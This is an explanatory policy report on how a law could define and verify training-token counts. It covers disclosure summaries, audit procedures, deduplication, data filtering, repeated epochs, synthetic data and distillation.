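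Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning in its description of the training text. A definition of training tokens would have to state whether the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning count too. Even in pretraining, a model may process a token without learning to predict it. To limit memorization when it trained Apertus, the Swiss National AI Institute removed the prediction target from about one token in 50, which would be some 340 billion of the model's 17 trillion training tokens.

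Finally, a law needs a rule for companies that build on another developer's model. If a company adds 200 billion tokens to a model already trained on 15 trillion, the count could be either 200 billion or 15.2 trillion. Counting only the new data, as the EU template does, would keep the modified model far below the threshold. To count everything, the company would need a figure that EU law doesn't require the original developer to share.

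### One training run, several counts

A hypothetical developer collects 30 trillion tokens of text and filters them down to a training set of 8 trillion with no duplicates. The developer pretrains the model on the whole set once, then on the best 1.5 trillion tokens two more times. Post-training uses 0.5 trillion tokens of new text, once each. Another company later trains the finished model on 0.2 trillion tokens of its own.

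| What the law counts | Trillions of tokens | Side of a 10-trillion line |
|---|---|---|
| All text collected for pretraining | 30 | Above |
| Unique tokens in pretraining | 8 | Below |
| Tokens seen in pretraining | 11 | Above |
| Unique tokens in all stages | 8.5 | Below |
| Tokens seen in all stages | 11.5 | Above |
| Unique tokens in pretraining, with a tokenizer that gives 30 percent more | 10.4 | Above |
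| Only the tokens that the other company added | 0.2 | Below |
| All tokens seen by the modified model | 11.7 | Above |

Each of these counts is defensible. A developer who wanted to avoid the threshold would probably report 8.5 trillion and could cite the EU template. A regulator who wanted the count to reflect the computation used in training would choose 11.5 trillion, which also includes the 3 trillion repeated tokens.

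### What developers disclose

Public information about training data became scarcer in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including the size of the training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least.

EU enforcement has since produced many more public summaries, but few precise numbers. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 by August 7, up from the four that researchers had found in January. The lab graded most of them C for transparency and found only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

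OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 both place text data in the "more than 10 trillion tokens" band and give no exact figure. In July 2026, Maynard compared 11 entries and found six in that band, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro family, xAI's Grok 4.5 and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. The other five were in the middle band.

A California law separate from SB 53, AB 2013, has since January 2026 also required developers of generative AI to publish the number of data points in their data sets. The law firm Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) says that developers may answer in general ranges. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers to "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content". That could mean 2 trillion tokens or 200 trillion, and it covers the company's systems as a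 group. xAI has challenged the law in court, arguing in part that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

Nobody outside the companies has confirmed these figures. Maynard describes all of the EU figures in the comparison as self-reported and unaudited. In *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework for the AI Act's Article 53(1)(d)*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) grade summaries on the assumption that each is correct unless it contradicts itself, so a good grade is not evidence that the token count is right.

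### What an auditor could confirm

An auditor with access to the stored training data could count the tokens again. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for the Metis-1.6 models, describes the kind of record an auditor would need. The developers divided their data into 806 files containing 804,755,808,835 tokens and computed hashes for the files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. An auditor could use the hashes to confirm that the files had not changed since the hashes were computed.

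A model trains on one batch of data per step, so an auditor can use the training logs to calculate how many tokens it processed by multiplying the number of steps by the number of tokens per batch. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a small model for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, or about 8.8 billion tokens in total. *Think Twice* reports larger numbers, including one model that took 219,280 steps. If that model went through the data once, each step must have used about 3.67 million tokens, which the auditor could compare with the batch size in the logs.

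The developer supplies both the files and the logs, so these checks can show that the listed data add up to the reported total but cannot rule out training on other data. An independent record of compute would help. If a cloud provider confirmed that a model with 405 billion parameters took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, dividing that figure by six times the parameter count would give about 15.6 trillion tokens seen. This estimate would expose a large understatement, though it could not separate new text from repeats.

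### Proving which data trained a model

A developer could train a model on private data first, continue with a public data set and disclose only the second stage. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises this possibility and proposes asking for checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved during training) and a record of the data used between them. An auditor could then repeat parts of the training and check whether the results matched. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original run.

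Choi and colleagues developed a cheaper procedure:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a code from the hashes of all the data. This code sets the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data, which makes it very hard to invent a different data set later that fits the same run.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Afterward, the auditor measures how well each checkpoint predicts samples of the data. Models temporarily memorize what they have just processed, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the data reported immediately before it.
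4. The auditor repeats the training between selected checkpoints and compares the resulting parameters with the saved ones.

They tested the procedure mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, but also on Pythia models with up to a billion. When the auditor sampled 1 percent of the data, the new tests used about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated segments.

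The memorization test worked well against developers who claimed to have used more data than they had. It could distinguish honest training from a run that secretly skipped even 5 percent of a segment's data. But a developer trying to stay below a token threshold would hide extra data, which the test cannot detect because the auditor does not have the hidden text.

An auditor can detect hidden data by repeating segments of the training. In the experiments, this method detected a segment with 50 percent extra text from the same source, and one with 5 percent extra data that was computer code. A modest addition could still go undetected if it is confined to a few segments that the auditor doesn't choose. That matters less for a token threshold than for copyright, where a single book may be important. If a developer hid data in a quarter of the segments, ten segments chosen at random would include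 at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94 percent.

Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and do not claim that the tests are provably secure. A developer might combine several forms of cheating, or misreport training settings to disguise a change. The auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the data, code and parameters. The procedure has to be in place before training starts, so a regulator could not apply all of it to an existing model.

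In principle, cryptography could remove the need to reveal the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system that produces such proofs for training. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Llama 3 405B has about 40,000 times as many parameters, and large training runs take hundreds of thousands of steps.

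Choi and colleagues' procedure is also hard to apply to reinforcement learning. It requires the developer to fix the data and their order before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during training.

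## How do deduplication and repeated epochs distort the count?

Deduplication, the removal of identical or similar items from a data set, can shrink the token count by anywhere from a few percent to almost 90 percent, often without making the resulting model worse. Repeating data over multiple epochs raises the number of tokens seen, though the model usually learns less from later passes. A threshold for unique tokens would ignore the repeats and a threshold for tokens seen would count them in full, so neither count reliably reflects how much the model has learned.

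### How developers find duplicates

Web text contains many duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) found that one 61-word sentence about wedding design appears 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus, even though C4's creators had tried to remove repeated paragraphs.

In the simplest form of exact deduplication, a program calculates a hash for each document and deletes any document whose hash has come up before. This misses a passage that recurs inside otherwise different documents. To find such passages, Lee and colleagues used a data structure called a suffix array:

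1. Join all the documents into one long sequence.
2. List the text from each position through to the end, in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana.
3. Compare neighbors in the list. Repeated passages end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do.
4. If two documents share at least 50 tokens in a row, delete that passage from one of them.

Exact matching often fails on pages that a program has generated from a template. C4 contains flight advertisements, for instance, that are identical except for the cities, countries and dates. Fuzzy deduplication can find these. The most common method, MinHash, estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them word by word. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they used it on FineWeb, a corpus built from a public archive of web pages called Common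 Crawl:

1. Cut each document into overlapping sequences of five words.
2. Apply 112 different hash functions to the sequences and keep the smallest value that each function produces. The more sequences two documents share, the more of these values will match.
3. Divide the 112 values into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values match in at least one group.
4. Link all documents that match directly or through other documents, and keep one from each linked set at random.

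Let s be the number of sequences that two documents share, divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. The method treats the documents as duplicates with probability 1 − (1 − s^8)^14, which is about 5 percent when s is 0.5, 77 percent when s is 0.75 and 99 percent when s is 0.85. A developer who chose other group sizes would get a different token count from the same text.

Semantic deduplication looks for items with similar content, even if the wording differs:

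1. A model converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places items with similar meanings close together.
2. An algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters, so that the program only has to compare items within the same cluster.
3. The program deletes all but one of any items whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes this procedure for video, with 10,000 clusters. When two clips matched, the developers kept the one with the higher resolution. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on small language models, combines exact and semantic deduplication. The model's developers first removed identical documents by hash, then those with a similarity to another document above 0.92, where 1 is the maximum.

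### How much text disappears, and what happens to the model

| Data | Method | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Exact passages of 50 tokens | 7 percent of tokens |
| RealNews, a news corpus | Exact passages of 50 tokens | 19 percent of tokens |
| Training pool for *MobileLLM-R2* | Hash, then semantic | 12 percent of tokens |
| Cosmos video | Semantic | About 30 percent of the data |
| FineWeb, each crawl separately | MinHash | 44 percent of tokens |
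| FineWeb, all crawls together | MinHash | 89 percent of tokens |

Lee and colleagues tested how deduplication affects model quality by training three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 dataset and two on deduplicated versions. The main benefit was less memorization. After one epoch, 1.9 percent of the tokens generated by the first model belonged to long passages copied from its training data, compared with less than 0.2 percent for the other two. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the first model, and one of them did clearly better on Wikipedia articles. They did worse only on test passages with near-copies in the original training set, where memorization helps.

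More thorough deduplication does not always produce better data. Penedo and colleagues started with 36 trillion tokens from 96 web crawls. When they removed duplicates across all the crawls, 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on that text scored little better than models trained on the original. When they deduplicated each crawl separately, 20 trillion tokens remained and the scores improved markedly. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were each trained on a sample of 350 billion tokens, so the differences in scores reflect the quality of the text, not its quantity.

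A crawl from 2013 helped explain the result. Deduplication across all crawls had removed about 90 percent of its text, and a model trained on the remaining 10 percent performed worse than one trained on the deleted text. The remaining pages had more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting. Penedo and colleagues had started with the newest crawl and worked backward, deleting whatever newer crawls already contained. Good pages presumably stay online longer, so this procedure would have removed them from the old crawl and left the junk. The researchers suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with only a few copies can do harm.

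Later work has not settled how much to remove. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) acknowledges the FineWeb result but still deduplicated all its web data together, because there was so much that losing some good documents mattered less. In *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing training sets, semantic deduplication lowered the average score slightly, from 27.5 to 27.1.

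A rule based on unique tokens would need a legal definition of a duplicate. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) calls large-scale deduplication "necessarily imperfect" and says that different definitions of a duplicate can be valid. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) adds that near-copies and reworded templates remain even after aggressive deduplication, and that what counts as a duplicate changes as data sets grow. Without a fixed definition, a developer with FineWeb's 36 trillion tokens could defensibly report either 20 trillion or 4 trillion unique tokens.

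### Quality filtering

Developers also remove text they expect to teach the model little, whether or not it is a duplicate, and they usually start with simple rules. Penedo and colleagues deleted pages on which very few lines ended in punctuation, too many lines were short, or repeated lines made up too much of the text. These three rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 percent. After this and other filtering, FineWeb contained 15 trillion tokens.

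A classifier, a small model that scores each document, can remove much more. To make a subset called FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings. They applied the smaller model to all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. They also trained one model on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and an otherwise identical model on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 33 percent for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57 percent, compared with 46 percent.

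Li and colleagues started with a pool of 240 trillion tokens and reduced it to 3.8 trillion:

1. They applied simple rules and removed duplicates.
2. They trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a set of instructions with answers and from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were random web pages.
3. They scored the remaining documents and kept the top 10 percent.

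Keeping only the top 10 percent worked better than keeping 15 or 20 percent. With the same amount of training, the average score across 22 tasks fell from 41.0 to 39.8 and 38.7 as the filter became more lenient. Li and colleagues also compared their models with others of similar size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on FineWeb-Edu | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 37.3 percent |
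| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.8 percent |
| Trained on filtered DataComp-LM text | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 50.8 percent |
| The same text plus code and mathematics | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 63.7 percent |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 66.2 percent |

The model trained on 0.28 trillion tokens of filtered text outscored Llama 2 7B on MMLU, although Meta trained Llama on seven times as many tokens. A threshold of 1 trillion tokens would cover only the weaker of the two. A threshold of 10 trillion would separate the last two models in the table, which differ by only 2.5 points. MMLU is one test, and Li and colleagues report that their models do less well on code and mathematics. They also trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can lower its token count and get a more capable model.

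How much text survives also depends on the design of the filters. *FLUX* (2026) describes a newer set of filtering tools that extracted 50 billion usable tokens from a single crawl, compared with 40 billion for the DataComp-LM method. It also reports better models, in tests with up to 3 billion parameters. Better filters can therefore raise both the token count and the quality of the data.

### What a repeated token is worth

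Strict filtering leaves less text, so developers often train on the best of it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much this repetition helps in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters were each trained on 178 billion tokens. One used only fresh text, while the other went through 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

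The researchers assumed that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction of what it has not yet learned from the text, so that each repeat is worth slightly less than the one before. Adding up the value of all the passes gives, to a close approximation:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- **D′** is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would have been worth as much to the model.
- **U** is the number of unique tokens.
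- **R** is the number of extra passes after the first. Training for four epochs gives R = 3.
- **R*** is a constant that describes how slowly repeats lose their value. The researchers estimated it at about 15.4 from 182 of their training runs.
- **e** is the mathematical constant 2.718.

With 1 trillion unique tokens and four passes, the formula gives 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)), or about 3.7 trillion. With 16 passes, it gives 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−15/15.4)), or about 10.6 trillion. Each pass adds less than the one before, and the sixteenth adds only about 0.4 trillion. The total cannot exceed 1 + 15.4, or 16.4 trillion, no matter how many passes follow.

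| Passes through 1 trillion tokens | Unique tokens | Tokens seen | Effective data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 8 | 1 trillion | 8 trillion | 6.6 trillion |
| 16 | 1 trillion | 16 trillion | 10.6 trillion |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion |

Under a rule based on unique tokens, all five runs would count as 1 trillion. A developer could stay below a 10-trillion-token threshold and still get the benefit of more than 10 trillion by repeating the data 16 times. A rule based on tokens seen would prevent this but could overstate the value of repetition. Twelve passes would count as 12 trillion tokens and cross the threshold, although by the formula they are worth only about 8.9 trillion. A developer who trained once on 9.5 trillion fresh tokens would get more benefit and stay below the threshold.

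### When more repetition makes a model worse

Under the formula, the benefit of repetition can level off but never reverse. In practice, a model can overfit, learning the details of its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs and excluded those they could identify when they estimated R*. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found the same problem when they repeatedly trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, and the loss fell at first and then rose. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar rise after too many repeats, both in pretraining and in fine-tuning.

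Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore propose a formula that counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh but adds a penalty to the predicted loss. In its simplest version, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant estimated from experiments. The penalty grows with each extra pass and is larger for big models and small data sets. The new formula predicted results better than the older one, even on the data Muennighoff and colleagues had published.

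To test the formula, Lovelace and colleagues trained three models on the same 500 million unique tokens with the same compute, 2 × 10^19 FLOP. They used a different formula to choose each model's size and number of epochs. Perplexity is a version of loss, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Epochs | Tokens seen | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 10 | 5 billion | 20.4 |
| 0.95 billion | 7 | 3.5 billion | 19.3 |
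| 2.2 billion | 3 | 1.5 billion | 17.7 |

The model that saw the fewest tokens performed best, so ranking the three by tokens seen would reverse their order by performance. A count of unique tokens would not distinguish between them.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly by comparing each model trained on repeated data with models of the same size trained only on fresh data. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeats fell to half a fresh token after four to ten epochs, depending mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. Under the older formula, with R* = 15.4, that drop would take about 25 epochs. Chai and Xiong used small models, most of them under a billion parameters, and left out some common safeguards against overfitting, so repeats could keep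 their value for longer in a large commercial model.

The best number of epochs also depends on the model's size. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when they increased the amount of web text in proportion to model size.

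### Better ways to reuse data

How much a model gains from repeated data depends on how developers train it. Kim and colleagues found that overfitting largely disappeared when they used up to 30 times the usual amount of weight decay, a technique that keeps a model's parameters small. They also trained five models with 1.4 billion parameters each on the same text and averaged their predictions. Together, the models did as well as the standard method would have with 3.75 times as much data. The researchers estimate that unlimited compute would raise this advantage to 5.17 times.

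They then tried the approach on mathematics, starting from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text scored 40.6 percent across three tests when their predictions were averaged. A single copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. Running eight models takes more computation than running one, but in a separate experiment, one small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83 percent of the group's advantage.

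Diffusion language models are another way to get more from limited data. Ordinary models learn to predict the next token, while the most common diffusion models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a text, so each pass is a somewhat different exercise. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when data is scarce and compute is plentiful. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes this advantage mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and finds that ordinary models can do as well with similar techniques and weight decay.

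In post-training, repeating data can improve a model more than adding fresh data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason step by step. One version trained for many epochs on 200 examples, and the others trained for one epoch on much larger sets, with the same number of training steps. The 200-example version improved more on math and science tests and lost less of its general knowledge. The formula for effective data cannot describe this result, because under it a repeated token is never worth more than a fresh one.

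In these studies, the first few passes over the data in pretraining are worth nearly as much as fresh text, at least when the data set is not too small for the model. The studies differ on the value of later passes, which depends on the training method. Most of the newer experiments use models with 2 billion parameters or fewer and at most a few billion unique tokens, so it is uncertain how well their numbers apply to frontier models.

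### Could a law count effective data?

In principle, a law could set its threshold in effective tokens and fix R* at 15.4. Tax law similarly assigns a standard depreciation rate to machines that wear out at different speeds. The developer would report its unique tokens and number of passes, and the regulator would apply the formula.

The result would depend heavily on the constant R*, however. Muennighoff and colleagues got 15.4 from a formula that also reduces the value of extra parameters when a model is too large for its data. When they applied the reduction only to data, the same 182 runs gave an R* of 2.9, and the formula fitted the results almost as well. With an R* of 2.9, 16 passes through 1 trillion tokens would count as 3.9 trillion fresh tokens instead of 10.6 trillion, so a 10-trillion-token threshold would cover the model only with the higher constant.

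A legal constant would also go out of date as training methods improved. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. A developer who adopted it would gain more from each repeat while the official count stayed the same. The regulator could adjust R* for different methods, but it would need to examine how each model was trained and run new experiments whenever developers changed methods.

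Two runs with the same model size, unique tokens and number of passes can still produce different results. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeating each portion of the data several times in a row was far worse than repeatedly going through the whole dataset. The type of data also mattered, since models trained on code did worse after 12 passes than after one, while models trained on ordinary web text still did better. Developers often repeat some sources more than others, so the regulator would need separate counts for each source, and possibly separate constants.

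An advantage of effective data over a count of unique tokens is that it depends less on the definition of a duplicate. FineWeb contained 20 trillion tokens when its creators deduplicated each crawl separately and 4 trillion when they deduplicated all the crawls together. If the larger set consisted of the smaller one repeated five times, the formula would value it at about 18 trillion fresh tokens. Depending on the definition, a regulator would then get 18 or 20 trillion using effective data, compared with 4 or 20 trillion using unique tokens. Real duplicates are much less evenly spread, though, and a few heavily repeated documents can do disproportionate harm. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times significantly degraded a model.

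For runs with only a few epochs, the formula would make little difference to the count. Four passes through 1 trillion tokens count as 4 trillion tokens seen and 3.7 trillion effective tokens, a difference of about 7 percent. By contrast, Serval's comparison of tokenizers found that token counts for the same English text differed by nearly 60 percent. The formula matters more when data is repeated many times, but researchers disagree most about its constants in that range. The formula also treats all fresh text as equally useful. By its measure, Llama 2 7B had seven times as much effective data as the DataComp-LM model that outscored it.

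## What do synthetic data and distillation do to the count?

Training on model-generated data weakens the connection between token count and capability. A developer can have a model rewrite the same web pages many times, which multiplies the count without adding many new facts. A developer can also train a model on a few billion tokens of a stronger model's answers, which barely changes the count but can greatly improve the model's reasoning. A law could add the stronger model's training data to the count, but it would then also cover very small models trained on those answers. The EU instead counts the compute used to generate the data, which leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model.

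### Where generated data comes from

Developers use generated data throughout training, and what a token count records depends on how they use it.

| Use | How developers make the data | What a token count records |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pretraining text | A model rewrites web pages or writes new documents | Every token, as if a person had written it |
| Distillation | A stronger "teacher" model answers prompts or rates possible next tokens, and a "student" model learns to imitate it | The text the student trains on, but nothing about the teacher's own training |
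| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores the attempts | The tasks alone, or the tasks and all the attempts, depending on the definition |

These uses overlap. A strong model that writes pretraining text, for example, also passes on some of what it knows.

### Synthetic text for pretraining

Developers make synthetic pretraining text mainly by asking a model to rephrase existing web pages, for instance as encyclopedia articles or as questions and answers, or to write new documents, such as textbook chapters on a list of topics. If a model rewrites each page of a 1-trillion-token corpus four times at about the same length, the corpus grows to about 5 trillion tokens. Exact deduplication would remove few of the rewrites because their wording differs, so even a count of unique tokens would be close to 5 trillion.

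*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data curation company DatologyAI, tests how useful synthetic text is as training data. The researchers trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and varied only the data.

| Training data | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, used twice | 45.5 percent |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, used once | 46.2 percent |
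| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus continuations written by a model | 46.2 percent |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus summaries written by a model | 46.7 percent |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus DatologyAI's own rewrites | 50.4 percent |

All five models would have the same count of tokens seen. Counting unique tokens would distinguish only the first model from the rest, even though the last model leads the other four by much more than they differ from one another.

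The model that wrote the continuations, Llama 3.1 8B, had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The researchers acknowledge that it may have added knowledge from that training, so the student had indirect access to far more than 10 billion tokens of human text. Writing the continuations also took more computation than training the student. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating 10 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a 1-billion-parameter student on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

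In a larger test, DatologyAI trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. The model trained on BeyondWeb data averaged 63.7 percent, compared with 56.6 percent for one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. It matched the RedPajama model's final score after only 23.2 billion tokens, about an eighth as many. Part of this advantage probably came from better source pages, since DatologyAI rewrote text from a filtered corpus. The BeyondWeb model beat one trained with Nvidia's synthetic data by only 2.6 points. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

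In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere found that the benefit of synthetic data depends on the type of text and how much of it developers use. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At larger data budgets, a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Used alone, rephrased text was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text was clearly worse. A mix with one-third textbook-style text overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mix with two-thirds did worse than web text. The comparison was with unfiltered web pages, so the gain over a carefully filtered corpus would probably be smaller.

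Studies also disagree about how the best share of synthetic text changes with model size. Kang and colleagues found that larger models benefited less from a high share. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite. In its trillion-token experiments, the best share rose from about 12.5 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 25 percent for a 6-billion-parameter model. A regulator therefore could not give synthetic tokens a fixed weight, because their value depends on the type of text, the rest of the data and the model trained on them.

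Knowing which model wrote the text would not help much either, at least when the model was rephrasing existing text. Kang and colleagues found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text, and *BeyondWeb* reports only small gains from generators larger than 3 billion.

### Model collapse

Synthetic text can also make models worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before it. Quality fell with each generation, an effect they called model collapse. One cause is that a finite sample leaves out rare material. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, chance of missing it. If it does, neither the next model nor its successors can learn the fact.

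Critics replied that developers don't usually throw away their human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the outcome changes if each generation's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulated, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times its first-generation value. In their experiments, small language models also avoided collapse when the researchers kept the old data.

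Kang and colleagues tested a single round of training on synthetic data. Rephrased text caused no degradation at the scales they studied, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. In practice, the risk seems to depend on whether developers keep enough varied human text. A token count doesn't measure this, since a corpus of 15 trillion tokens could be mostly human text or mostly the output of earlier models.

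### How distillation works

In distillation, a student can learn from a teacher's probabilities or from its written answers. The first method uses the fact that a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it chooses one. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might assign 95 percent to "Canberra" and 3 percent to "Sydney". The student learns to match all these probabilities by minimizing

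L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In ordinary pretraining, p is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for all others. With Llama 3's vocabulary, a teacher can supply about 128,000 probabilities for each token where ordinary text supplies one correct answer, but the token count increases by one in both cases. Humans may have written all of the text, with the teacher only assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, so a count of synthetic tokens would be zero.

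This method usually requires access to the teacher's internal outputs, so developers mainly use it with their own models or with models they can download. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff, cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters. Training it took 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher.

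The second method needs only the teacher's answers, which anyone with access to a chatbot or a paid programming interface can collect. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, discards bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest. The answers can include the teacher's intermediate reasoning, which gives the student a worked solution to imitate.

Whether distillation saves compute depends on how much of the teacher's compute is counted. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a paper from Apple researchers, compares four cases: counting none of the teacher's compute, only the compute to run it, only the compute to train it, or both. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student. If the developer must first train a teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is generally better. In all four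 cases, the best number of student tokens rises with the compute budget, as it does in ordinary training. Distillation looks most efficient when the teacher's compute is left out, as it would be under a law that counts only the student's tokens or compute.

### Small data sets, large gains

Two projects from early 2025 show how much a student model can learn from a small set of answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used its reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 training samples. Roughly 600,000 involved reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions. DeepSeek then trained six existing open models on the samples, without reinforcement learning.

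The 32-billion-parameter student, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult high school mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47.0 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

The second project, *s1* by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, used only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 56.7 percent, though the higher score also relied on making the model reason for longer when answering. The researchers chose the questions for quality, difficulty and variety from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool took more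 than 50 times as much chip time and gave similar results.

The main reply is that these small datasets work only because the models had already been pretrained on far more data. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, and Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was already present and their examples merely activated it. The DeepSeek results fit this explanation, because student models trained on the same 800,000 samples varied widely in ability with the base model.

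The reply justifies including the base model's data in the count, but including it doesn't make the count more informative. If DeepSeek's samples averaged 10,000 tokens, they came to 8 billion tokens, or about 0.04 percent of the base model's 18 trillion, so the base model and its much stronger student would have almost the same count.

### Distillation between developers

Developers now distill each other's models on a large scale, sometimes without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

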